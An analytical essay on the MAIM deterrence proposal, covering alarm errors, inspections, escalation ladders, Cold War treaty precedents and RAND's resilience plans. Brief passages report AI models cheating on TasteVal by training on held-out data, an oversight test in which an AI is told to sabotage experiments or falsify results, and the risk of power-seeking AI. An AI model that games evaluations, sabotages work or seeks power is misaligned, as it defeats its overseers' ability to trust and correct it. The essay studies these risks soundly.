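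Whether a state should act on an alarm depends on how much it would lose by acting. Suppose the watching state would lose 100 units from an unhindered recursion and 30 from retaliation for an open attack, and that sabotage would certainly stop the recursion. The state should attack openly only if it puts the chance of a real recursion above 30 percent. A single alarm has only a 15 percent chance of being right, so it is not enough, but an alarm that survives the second check is. If covert sabotage would bring a loss of only 5, the state should act on every alarm, and in the example it would sabotage 99 innocent cases in a year. A government would therefore be most tempted to act on poor evidence when using the mild, deniable attacks that MAIM's supporters prefer.

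Sabotaging too many obedient developers by mistake would also weaken the deterrent. A developer that faces a 90 percent chance of sabotage if it crosses the line and a 5 percent chance if it obeys has a strong reason to obey. If the risk when obeying rose to 40 percent, that reason would be much weaker.

Missed projects also weaken deterrence. In the earlier calculation, sabotage on its own had to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter. An agency that detects only 90 percent of forbidden projects cannot reach that rate, even if every act of sabotage works.

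### Getting inspectors inside

Inspections would reduce both kinds of error, because the important evidence is inside the datacenter. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals". Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and under this plan it could detect them only after using the threat to obtain inspections.

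He says a state could escape the circle only by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary datacenters or property unrelated to AI. He calls this a form of blackmail that states would have reason to resist, and says any openness it produced would need careful checking.

The problem is a little less circular than he suggests, because governments can learn something from satellites and spies before any inspector arrives, and they can easily see a refusal to admit inspectors. The United States obtained inspections in Iraq in 2002 by threatening war, although its information about Iraqi weapons was poor. But by March 2003 the IAEA had reported no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and the United States invaded anyway. Iraq was also far too weak to threaten the United States in return. China could refuse inspectors simply because it feared spying, and an American president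 who treated the refusal as proof of a recursion might be making the same mistake as in 2002.

The two governments have shown a small sign since September 2026 that they might prefer to talk. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline falls far short of an inspection, but officials could use it to explain their concerns before anyone makes a threat.

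Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest a way to inspect a datacenter without exposing its secrets. One reason a company would keep human inspectors out is that they might learn or leak valuable methods. An AI system installed on the site could instead read the code and the commands sent to the chips, compare them with the agreed rules, and ideally report to the other government only whether the site had complied. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the purpose to that of the Open Skies Treaty but describe the technology as speculative.

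AI auditing of research already exists in a simple form. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to check whether the models had cheated. It read the full record of every run and flagged suspicious results, which people then reviewed. The most common violation was training on data that the rules reserved for checking results. An AI system can therefore examine a large amount of research for specific breaches. But Jaffe and Sherburn owned all the records, and no government was trying to deceive their auditor. A state could give an inspector false records or move the forbidden work to an undeclared site. The inspected state would also worry that the other side had hidden spying software in the auditor. Neither state would trust an auditor that the other had built alone.

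Companies are letting in human evaluators. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR's finding that Anthropic's research was moving nearly twice as fast came out the following month. A rival would want this kind of information, and it came from an invited outsider rather than a spy. However, it is easier for a company to admit an American nonprofit than a Chinese official, and a Chinese government that suspected a secret American project would have little reason to rely on METR's word.

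Governments would also have to test an AI inspector before risking war on the basis of its findings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a related test of a company's own oversight, in which an AI system is told to sabotage experiments, plant hidden flaws or falsify results, and the testers count how often the company catches it. Two governments could similarly plant forbidden projects among permitted ones and measure how often the inspector detected them and how often it raised false alarms. The paper rates the feasibility of its test as only low to moderate, even for one organisation working on its own systems. Rival governments would first have to agree on which of the planted projects counted as forbidden.

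## Whether sabotage would stay limited or lead to war

Once a government decides, rightly or wrongly, that a rival has crossed its red line, it has to choose how severely to attack, and the rival then has to choose how severely to retaliate. Cold War strategists thought of such exchanges as an escalation ladder, and MAIM's proponents borrow the idea.

### Kahn's 44 rungs

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known escalation ladder, which has 44 rungs, in *On Escalation* (1965). The lowest rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which governments merely talk as though a dispute were serious, and the highest is "spasm or insensate war", in which both sides fire everything they have. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups.

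| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | Examples | Threshold above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Shows of force, harassing acts of violence | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war, nuclear ultimatums | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war, evacuation of most city dwellers | Central sanctuary |
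| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | A demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland | Central war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces | City targeting |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Attacks on cities | None |

Kahn described escalation as a ladder to show officials how many choices they had short of all-out war, and where they might stop. Many people assumed that any fighting between the superpowers would reach that point immediately. A threshold on the ladder is a change so obvious that both sides can recognise it without having agreed on it, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. Kahn did not expect a real crisis to follow the ladder in order, since governments could skip rungs or climb back down.

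He meant the ladder to help the United States use the risk of war to win confrontations, as well as to limit that risk. A country has what he called escalation dominance if it holds the advantage on one rung and has less to fear than its opponent from moving to the next, so it can press the opponent to give way.

### Five steps for AI

The ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is much shorter.

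| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Steal details of a rival's AI projects |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to spoil training data or degrade a training run |
| Overt cyberattack | Disable a datacenter's cooling or the power plant that supplies it |
| Physical attack | Strike the datacenter |
| Broader hostilities | Threaten assets unrelated to AI, or climb the existing military ladder |

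The fourth step would break what Kahn called the central sanctuary, the understanding that each superpower's homeland is off limits. He placed that threshold above local nuclear war because he thought the superpowers might use a few nuclear weapons abroad before they attacked each other's territory. He was writing before long-range conventional missiles could hit a single building, so his order is not a reliable guide to how leaders would see a strike on a datacenter today. The AI ladder is still steeper than his, with only one step, an overt cyberattack, between secret tampering and an attack on a nuclear power's homeland. Kahn's ladder had more than a dozen steps between harassment and the same point.

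Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side's readiness to sabotage to be "common knowledge", meaning that each side knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on. A government that suffered a cyberattack would then recognise it as a protest against one AI project rather than the start of a war. They compare this to the way nuclear rivals charted the steps towards a launch.

The rivals did very little of this charting together. Kahn's ladder was one American's list, and Soviet officials publicly dismissed the idea that a nuclear war could stay limited. The United States and China would have to do better. They have at least started to discuss AI, which was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. That visit prompted *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

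A shared escalation ladder could be useful even without a treaty. In the MIRI critique, Abecassis says small early attacks would give the builder a chance to back down and let the attacker find out whether stronger measures were necessary. They could also show that the attacker was serious. Washington might take a purely verbal threat from China for a bluff because, as Delaney notes, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

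However, the steps are hard to tell apart in cyberspace. A hacker who gets into a datacenter's cooling controls may want to study them, to spoil one training run, or to be able to shut the site down in a war. The intrusion looks the same in each case until the hacker acts. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) argued that states tend to see such intrusions as threats even when the intruder's purpose is defensive. In February 2024 American agencies announced that Chinese state hackers had hidden in American communications, energy, transport and water systems, apparently to disrupt them in a future conflict. If the same hackers turned off the power to a datacenter, officials would have to guess whether they would attack the rest of the grid too.

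### How often cyberattacks have led to force

The record so far is encouraging about the lower steps of escalation. After Stuxnet, American officials blamed Iran for attacks that disrupted the websites of American banks and for a virus that wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, but Iran did not respond with missiles. Erica and Shawn Lonergan found in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that hacking between states had rarely led to military force. In a 2019 study by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans who were asked about hypothetical attacks were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same damage.

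Cyberattacks seldom escalate partly because they are usually weak. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that very few have had a large impact, even in wars involving the most skilled states. An attack that seriously delayed a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars would go beyond this experience. So the evidence that cyberattacks don't lead to war comes mostly from attacks too small to do what MAIM requires.

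Nuclear powers have rarely struck each other openly. In May 2025 India and Pakistan hit each other's air bases with missiles and drones during four days of fighting, then agreed to a ceasefire. Nuclear powers can therefore bomb each other's territory and stop. But India was responding to a terrorist attack, and neither government thought the other was about to gain permanent control over it.

### Deterring the saboteur

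Wildeford and Delaney argue that a maiming attack can itself be deterred. A state that thinks its victim would probably respond with war may prefer to accept the risk of a rival's superintelligence. They say the first Trump administration declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

The review was less explicit than that. It said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure or on the systems that control nuclear forces. The passage does not name cyberattacks, though a severe one could qualify. The Biden administration's 2022 review set a higher bar but kept the option, saying that nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". A ruined training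 run would hardly meet either description, but an attack that blacked out several states to stop a datacenter might.

China has promised since its first test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. American officials do not entirely trust the promise, but under it China would respond to an American strike on a Chinese datacenter with conventional weapons or cyberattacks. It could fire missiles at American bases in Japan or Guam, or use its access to American infrastructure to disrupt it. On paper, then, only a Chinese attack on an American project risks a nuclear response.

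Neither government's threat to retaliate is fully credible, because retaliating would be dangerous and would not restore the lost project. But retaliation would serve a purpose if it stopped further attacks, so a victim that expected a long campaign of sabotage would have reason to retaliate after the first attack.

The objection's strength depends on the type of attack. Suppose sabotage is worth B to the attacker. The victim identifies the attacker with probability a and then retaliates with probability r, inflicting a loss of L on the attacker. The attack makes sense if B exceeds a × r × L. The numbers below are invented.

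| Attack | Worth to attacker (B) | Identified (a) | Retaliation (r) | Loss (L) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 10 | 40% | 50% | 20 | 4 |
| Overt cyberattack | 20 | 90% | 70% | 30 | 19 |
| Missile strike | 40 | 100% | 90% | 100 | 90 |

Here the threat of retaliation deters the missile strike, is almost enough to deter the overt cyberattack, and has little effect on covert sabotage. MAIM would therefore lose its most destructive options. But an attacker that believed its survival was at stake might value the strike at 200 instead of 40, and would then launch it despite the expected loss.

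Wildeford and Delaney describe a policy that exploits this weakness. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any maiming attack, protect its datacenters, and make its progress hard to track. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without firm agreement on red lines. The promise would work only if China left alone an American project it feared. If China attacked anyway, the United States would have to go to war or break its promise.

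### Losing the lower steps

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that covert sabotage would become harder as AI progresses. A state-backed project may eventually have thousands of AI systems finding and fixing its software flaws, along with much better physical security and surveillance. Cyberattacks might fail too. Deterrence would then depend on the threat to fire missiles, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation".

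In the possible failure they describe, a government hides its most advanced work, and its rival wrongly concludes that the work is going on in a particular datacenter. The rival has no quieter way to stop the work, so it considers missiles. The attacker in the example above would have to choose between an attack with an expected loss of 90 and no attack.

Rehman and colleagues had this kind of pressure in mind when they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A nuclear hair trigger means keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes, for fear that an attack would destroy them on the ground. A state that relied on sabotage might lose its access to a rival's project by waiting, because the developer could repair a software flaw or move the project out of reach at any time. An intelligence agency with a way into a rival's datacenter would therefore have reason to use it while it still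 worked, perhaps before anyone was sure that the project was forbidden.

Ordinary failures could also provoke a response. The NonZero Newsletter, which Robert Wright edits, describes a scenario in which one AI power mistakes "some cyber-snafu" for the start of a cyberattack and strikes back in desperation. The danger is greater if the other side has announced that it is ready to attack, because engineers investigating a failure would then have a reason to suspect that side.

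### An unplanned shot over Cuba

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island, not Nikita Khrushchev, had given the order. They had failed to reach their commander and did not ask Moscow.

Kennedy and his advisers assumed that the Soviet leadership had ordered the shot. In recordings of their meeting, Kennedy calls it "much of an escalation by them". It was the first time in the crisis that either side had killed anyone on the other. Four days earlier, the advisers had agreed that if this happened, American aircraft would attack the missile site responsible, which would probably have killed some of its Soviet crew. Kennedy chose to wait, and he and Khrushchev reached a settlement the next day.

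A shootdown was a clear step on the Americans' escalation ladder, and they had a response ready. But the plan assumed that Moscow would have ordered the shootdown, so it did not help them read the event correctly. They avoided a worse clash because the president ignored the plan. An escalation ladder for AI would have the same weakness. A military hacking unit might do more damage than its government intended, or act before receiving an order to stop, and a rival that knew the ladder well would conclude that the government had chosen to escalate.

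Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this the danger of "someone who doesn't get the word", a phrase from Kennedy's remark that same day about a different U-2, which had strayed over Siberia. They apply it to beliefs as well as orders. MAIM restrains a government only if its leaders already think rivals fear its AI projects enough to attack, and there may always be a leader who has not understood this.

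### How much of the danger comes from the race

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute these dangers, like the others, to the race for superintelligence. They say that rational states will escalate unless they take cooperative measures, whether or not anyone has written a doctrine.

One way to test this answer is to ask which dangers would remain if the United States and China both ignored the proposal.

| Danger | If nobody adopts MAIM | What adopting it would change |
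|---|---|---|
| Misjudging a rival's progress | Remains | Ties the judgement to a plan of attack |
| War to prevent a monopoly | Remains if leaders fear a monopoly | Offers milder options first, but may spread the fear |
| A failure mistaken for sabotage | Remains | Makes sabotage a more likely suspect |
| A small attack mistaken for the start of a war | Remains, perhaps at its worst | Reduces it, if both sides accept the same ladder |
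| Unauthorised or excessive attacks | Remains, since states already have hacking units | Adds units with access to AI projects and orders to be ready |
| Having to carry out a threat to stay believable | Mostly absent | Creates it |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about most of the table. In the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, Kreps argues that uncertainty before AGI arrives will raise the risk of miscalculation, an argument that does not rely on threats of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several more ways a race could lead to nuclear war. Swarms of autonomous weapons might do enormous damage without crossing an obvious threshold for a nuclear response. A government might believe, even wrongly, that its rival could use AI to find its missiles and submarines. Faster military decisions would leave less time for a call on a hotline.

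In September 1962 Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that they were there, he told his advisers that he should have said "we don't care". He thought that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the danger. A government that promised to disable any intelligence recursion could likewise feel bound to carry out an attack it no longer wanted, in order to protect its reputation.

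The second row depends on what leaders believe now. Mazarr observes that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. American officials assume they are ahead and will stay there, while most reports on Chinese experts suggest they see a long contest over putting AI to use. If so, the dangers that Hendrycks and Khoja consider unavoidable are not yet great. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney lists policies that include raising China's concern about such a race and drawing up war plans for stopping a rival's AI. Both would make the deterrent more credible, but they would also create some of the fear that Hendrycks and Khoja say exists without such policies.

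The proposal's supporters have their strongest case if leaders on both sides become frightened and have no doctrine or agreed steps to follow. A government in that position might go directly to its most violent option, so a known escalation ladder would be worth having, even an imperfect one.

### Choosing between deterrence and a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing and consider deterrence a possible alternative, but they "cannot determine which of the two incurs a higher risk of nuclear escalation". They expect deterrence to be temporary because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do more with smaller datacenters, and they think it could well end in escalation if the rivals have not reduced their threats by then. They are also unsure how deterrence would affect the danger from AI itself. It would allow more time for safety research, but it might also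 lead states to build AI systems meant to overpower or police their rivals, which could encourage those systems to seek power.

Delaney compares the value of a successful MAIM regime with that of an American race. Both depend on the chance of solving alignment (getting AI to do reliably what its developers intend), for which MAIM would allow more time, and on how good the resulting future would be. That future would be shared with China under MAIM and dominated by America after a race. The risk of a nuclear war triggered by sabotage has to count against MAIM.

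Suppose that the extra time raises the chance of solving alignment from 60 to 80 percent, that both futures are equally good, and that war and failed alignment are each worth nothing. Suppose an unrestrained race has a 5 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. Racing is then worth 0.95 × 0.6, or 0.57, and MAIM is better as long as its own chance of nuclear war is below about 29 percent. If the extra time raises the chance of solving alignment only to 65 percent, the limit falls to about 12 percent. If an American government considers a shared future only three-quarters as good as one it dominates, the limit is 5 percent even when the chance of solving alignment rises to 80 percent, the same as the risk of war from racing.

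People who agree about the risk of war can therefore still disagree about MAIM because they disagree about alignment or China. The Chinese government would also weigh the outcomes differently, since it would place little value on a future dominated by the United States.

### What players do in exercises

Researchers have no real case to study, so they have turned to exercises. In the games Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, Abecassis saw American and Chinese teams slow each other's projects through secret sabotage, and he describes the result as stable. This fits the example of the deterred saboteur, which would lead us to expect players to use low-risk attacks and avoid the rest.

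But a game lasts for hours or days, while real governments might sabotage each other for years. If each act had a 1 percent chance of setting off a wider conflict, and the two sides together carried out ten acts a year, the chance of such a conflict would be about 10 percent after one year and 40 percent after five. At 0.1 percent per act, it would be about 5 percent after five years. No game can show which rate is closer to the truth, because an exchange could look stable for an afternoon at either one.

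*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, a scenario from RAND's Day After AGI exercises in which participants had to recommend an American response to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what each of them meant by "AGI". Those who believed the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Acting that hastily would remove the slow review in which someone might notice a mistake.

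In another scenario from the series, Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on it describes a simulated meeting of the president's most senior security advisers. The participants needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response, and they favoured incompatible actions depending on whom they blamed. A victim that blames the wrong country for an attack may retaliate against that country, even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that attribution does not matter beforehand.

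An exercise can also escalate without any sabotage. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The moderator made that judgement, so it does not show how China would behave, but it illustrates how a rival can respond somewhere else. Kahn called this compound escalation, and an escalation ladder that lists only attacks on AI projects omits it.

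Nuclear war games have had very different results. Reid Pauly (2018) studied American games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In 1983 the Pentagon held a much larger game, Proud Prophet, in which the secretary of defense secretly took part. According to Paul Bracken, a political scientist who was involved, the American side tried limited nuclear strikes, hoping the Soviet side would stop fighting. The Soviet side answered with a far larger attack, and the game ended in a general nuclear war.

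## Two lessons from Cold War arms control: stay vulnerable or become hard to disarm

From the 1960s, the superpowers negotiated limits on their weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude from those negotiations that rivals should keep their AI projects vulnerable to each other's sabotage. Analysts at RAND draw the opposite conclusion from the same decades and argue that each side should make its own projects hard to disable. Both views have a basis in history, because the Cold War balance depended on leaving some things exposed and protecting others.

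### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It banned defending a whole country against long-range missiles. Each side could have two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. In 1974 the two countries reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States built a site in North Dakota to protect its Minuteman missiles, then closed it within months because Congress thought it was not worth the money.

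An example with invented numbers shows why a country might leave its own cities undefended. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one of them builds a defence that can stop 80. If the other side fires all of its missiles, 920 get through and the defence has achieved almost nothing. But if the defended country strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles, the defence can stop 80 of the remaining 100, and only 20 get through. A weak defence is therefore most useful to the side that attacks first. A rival that understands this will want more missiles, and in a crisis it may want to fire them early.

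Soviet leaders did not accept this at first. Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in New Jersey in June 1967. As McNamara remembered it, Kosygin answered angrily that defence was moral and attack was not. His government signed the treaty five years later, partly because it feared that American engineers would build the better defence. This precedent supports Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that governments will come to accept ideas about AI that now sound strange.

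Each side checked the other's compliance mostly by satellite, and the treaty forbade interfering with those satellites. In 1983 American analysts noticed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty, and later dismantled it. Countries might be able to check a ban on burying datacenters in a similar way, since excavations on that scale are hard to hide. In 2021 independent American researchers used commercial satellite pictures to find more than 100 new missile silos in the Chinese desert.

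The treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defence.

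The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, which would be ample for MAIM, since MAIM has to last only until governments can move to something more stable. But the United States left the treaty when it was far stronger than Russia and saw less reason to accept limits. A state falling behind in AI would most need its rival to keep a similar agreement in the same situation, when the rival is far ahead and sees less reason to accept limits.

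The treaty also differs from MAIM because it left cities exposed, and an enemy would destroy those only in a nuclear war. A government could therefore keep its cities safe by keeping the peace. Under MAIM, a rival might attack a datacenter in peacetime to stop the work inside. The treaty did let each side defend some of its missiles, because it would need them to retaliate. Datacenters resemble cities because they serve ordinary customers, and missile silos because they could produce military power, so the treaty supports both leaving them exposed and protecting them.

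Hendrycks and Khoja would let developers keep some protection, but they want states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as "a drastic escalation". That limit would be difficult to define. The ABM negotiators faced a similar problem with anti-aircraft missiles, which a country might secretly improve until they could stop ballistic missiles too. After the drone strikes on Amazon's datacenters in the Gulf, a stronger roof would be a sensible precaution for any operator, but it might also withstand some of the attacks that MAIM depends on.

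### Open Skies

Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Nikita Khrushchev rejected this as spying. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and countries from both sides of the Cold War signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992. It came into force only in January 2002, ten years after the Soviet Union broke up, so it did little to stabilise the Cold War.

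Thirty-four countries eventually took part. Members could inspect any part of one another's territory from the air, including military bases. The inspecting country gave 72 hours' notice and used an unarmed aircraft whose cameras could show objects about 30 centimetres across. Officials from the host country flew on board, and every member could buy copies of the pictures. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together. Members had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020.

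By then Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and had refused to allow them near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States cited these restrictions when it withdrew from the treaty in November 2020. Russia followed in December 2021. Most other members stayed, but the treaty no longer covers the two countries whose rivalry prompted it.

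Hendrycks and his co-authors invoke the spirit of Open Skies when they argue for letting rivals see into AI projects. The treaty is a good example of governments giving up some secrecy to reassure one another. The treaty's observation flights were especially useful to countries without good spy satellites, and officials who flew together learned to work together. But rivals would learn little more about a datacenter from aerial photographs than from the satellite pictures that the United States and China can already take without anyone's permission.

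The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a much closer precedent for the AI-run inspections MAIM's supporters want, which would check a datacenter's work without revealing its secrets. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived outside a rocket plant in Utah. At Votkinsk, the Americans could X-ray part of a missile in its container to check that it was not a banned type, without taking the missile apart. The Soviet Union agreed to the treaty after forty years of rivalry, when Mikhail Gorbachev badly wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race.

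### Missile sites and "city avoidance"

Hendrycks and his co-authors also advise governments to put large datacenters far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. They say the superpowers deliberately placed missile silos and command centres away from large populations, and they call this principle "city avoidance".

The label "city avoidance" comes from a different policy, described in McNamara's "No Cities" speech of 1962, which concerned where the United States aimed its weapons, not where it put them.

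The claim about siting is only partly right. Most Minuteman silos were on the thinly populated plains of Montana, Wyoming and the Dakotas, but the Air Force also chose those sites because the land was cheap, there were bases nearby, and missiles fired from Soviet submarines would take longer to reach them than to reach the coast. Elsewhere it put weapons close to cities. In the early 1960s it built 18 silos for its largest missile, the Titan II, in a ring around Tucson, Arizona, although local scientists warned about fallout. The Strategic Air Command had its headquarters just outside Omaha, and the Pentagon is across the river from Washington. Soviet leaders would have run a war from bunkers in and around Moscow.

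Distance also offered little safety from nuclear weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) that a Soviet attack on American missile silos alone could kill 2 million to 20 million people, mainly through fallout carried by the wind.

An episode in missile defence fits the advice better. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors, some of them to be based near large cities. People in the suburbs of Boston, Chicago and Seattle protested against having the weapons nearby. In 1969 Nixon replaced the plan with Safeguard, which moved the first sites to missile fields in the northern plains. Public opposition was one reason for the change, and it might affect datacenters too if people came to see them as targets.

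The advice is reasonable despite the poor precedent. A conventional missile strike on a datacenter would not spread fallout as a nuclear strike on a silo would, so distance would protect people better. Distance would help less if the attacker disabled the datacenter's power plant, as Hendrycks prefers, because that plant might also supply homes and hospitals. A remote datacenter would therefore need its own power supply.

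But remoteness also makes an attack easier to order. A leader who would never bomb a building in central Memphis might consider bombing one in an empty part of Texas. For supporters of MAIM this is partly an advantage, because it makes the threat more believable. If deterrence fails, though, remoteness could lead to more attacks, with fewer deaths in each.

### Projects that can survive an attack

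The RAND proposals start from the secure second strike, which left neither superpower much to gain from attacking first. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, a four-part proposal from February 2026, aims to do something similar for AI.

First, the United States would turn its promise not to attack China's AI projects into a formal doctrine. It would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate other countries. Mazarr accepts that promises will not remove suspicion when there is so little trust, but he hopes they will provide a basis for further steps, such as cooperation to stop terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

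The second part is better intelligence about AI in China and elsewhere, including ways to detect accidents and identify attackers. The third is enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr includes money for using AI as well as building models.

He emphasizes the fourth part, resilience, the most. The United States would disperse and conceal its AI infrastructure, defend it against hackers and physical attack, and keep spare capacity. It would also strengthen the rest of society, for instance by protecting power and water systems, training people to cope with disasters and preparing essential services to run with damaged equipment.

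He argues that society needs this protection because the main danger is an accumulation of separate harms rather than one country's sudden leap to supremacy. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system might cause unintended damage. Bombing a Chinese datacenter would do little to prevent either. He also doubts that even very intelligent AI would give a country an advantage in every field at once. In his view, biology and military strategy involve too many interacting causes for intelligence alone to master them quickly, and new scientific ideas must still be tested and new products manufactured.

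The mathematics of 2026 partly fits this picture. AI systems proved famous conjectures within weeks, while drugs that AI helped find still need years of trials. However, some military advantages, such as finding software flaws, depend very little on factories or trials.

Mazarr wants the United States to hide parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. These aims would conflict if China followed the same advice, because each side would find it harder to see the other's infrastructure, and neither could easily confirm that the other was advancing as gradually as Mazarr expects.

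Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put less trust in any particular forecast. They sketched their plan in an essay the day after Mazarr published his, and RAND released the full paper in April. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it before retaliating, rather than launching at the first warning. A country can safely do that only if its forces will survive.

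AGI Rideout has two main aims. One is to make American AI companies and the systems they rely on more resilient, so that a rival would gain little by attacking them. The other is to develop ways of countering new weapons that a rival creates with AI, so that a lead in AI does not give the rival a chance to attack. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open whichever way the race goes, but they do not offer a way to win the race or slow it.

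The second aim addresses a threat that protecting datacenters cannot. Suppose China used AI to develop a much better way of finding submarines. American submarines would be vulnerable even if American datacenters were safe. The United States would need quieter vessels, decoys or another countermeasure before China could use its discovery. If the United States could count on finding one, it would have less reason to attack Chinese AI projects in advance.

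According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review and a weak source, Frelinger and Mueller propose an agency to speed up responses to new threats and a national intelligence centre for AI. The reviewer sees a contradiction here, because they criticise MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet expect the new centre to notice dangerous uses of AI in time. But noticing a dangerous use can be easier than judging how close a rival is to AGI. A navy would eventually have to test a new way of finding submarines at sea, where foreign intelligence could look for it. A cyberweapon might give no such warning.

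The reviewer also doubts that the plan would be cheap. To illustrate the tradeoff for a company with invented numbers, suppose that spreading a project over many sites lengthens a training run from 100 days to 120, because the chips have to communicate over longer distances. An attack would delay a single-site project by 200 days, but it would destroy only a tenth of a dispersed project's chips and delay it by about 13 days. Dispersal then saves time on average only if the chance of an attack during the run is above about 11 percent.

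Few companies today would put the chance of an attack that high, so they have little commercial reason to disperse. A government might still pay them to, because it worries about the risk of war as well as the lost time. But the weak commercial incentive supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point that protection competes with progress, at least until the threat of attack becomes much more serious.

### How protection looks from outside

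In September 2025, before either RAND proposal appeared, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that a secret, heavily fortified race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation".

This objection applies more strongly to hiding projects than to strengthening them. A government that sees its rival building a bunker can at least ask what it is for, but when it only suspects a secret project, it cannot tell whether the project exists or how far along it is, and may assume the worst.

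Cold War arms control often gave each superpower a fair idea of the size of the other's forces without making those forces easy to destroy. The superpowers let each other harden silos and hide submarines in the ocean, but they wanted to know how many missiles there were. Each could count the other's submarines by satellite as they left the shipyards. Under the START treaty of 1991, each side could ask the other to bring mobile missile launchers into the open so that satellites could photograph them.

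Governments could try something similar with AI by strengthening large datacenters while declaring where they are and how many chips they hold. This would address part of the objection about panic without requiring either side to stay easy to attack. But chip counts would be a poorer measure of a country's AI than missile counts are of the damage it can do.

A deeper difficulty is that protecting datacenters has a different effect from protecting missiles. If both superpowers have missiles that would survive an attack, neither can gain much by launching first, even if one has twice as many. But if both have datacenters that would survive, the country ahead in AI can keep extending its lead, and its rival has lost the means of stopping it.

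This matters little if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects. But if an intelligence recursion could put one country years ahead within months, the other would have a strong reason to attack before the protection was finished. Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures are a partial answer, but a country several years behind might not be able to produce them fast enough.

The two kinds of advice also suit different countries. The United States believes it is ahead, so it has more to gain by protecting its projects. Both RAND proposals are addressed to the American government. A Chinese strategist who expected China to remain behind might prefer MAIM, even though Americans proposed it.

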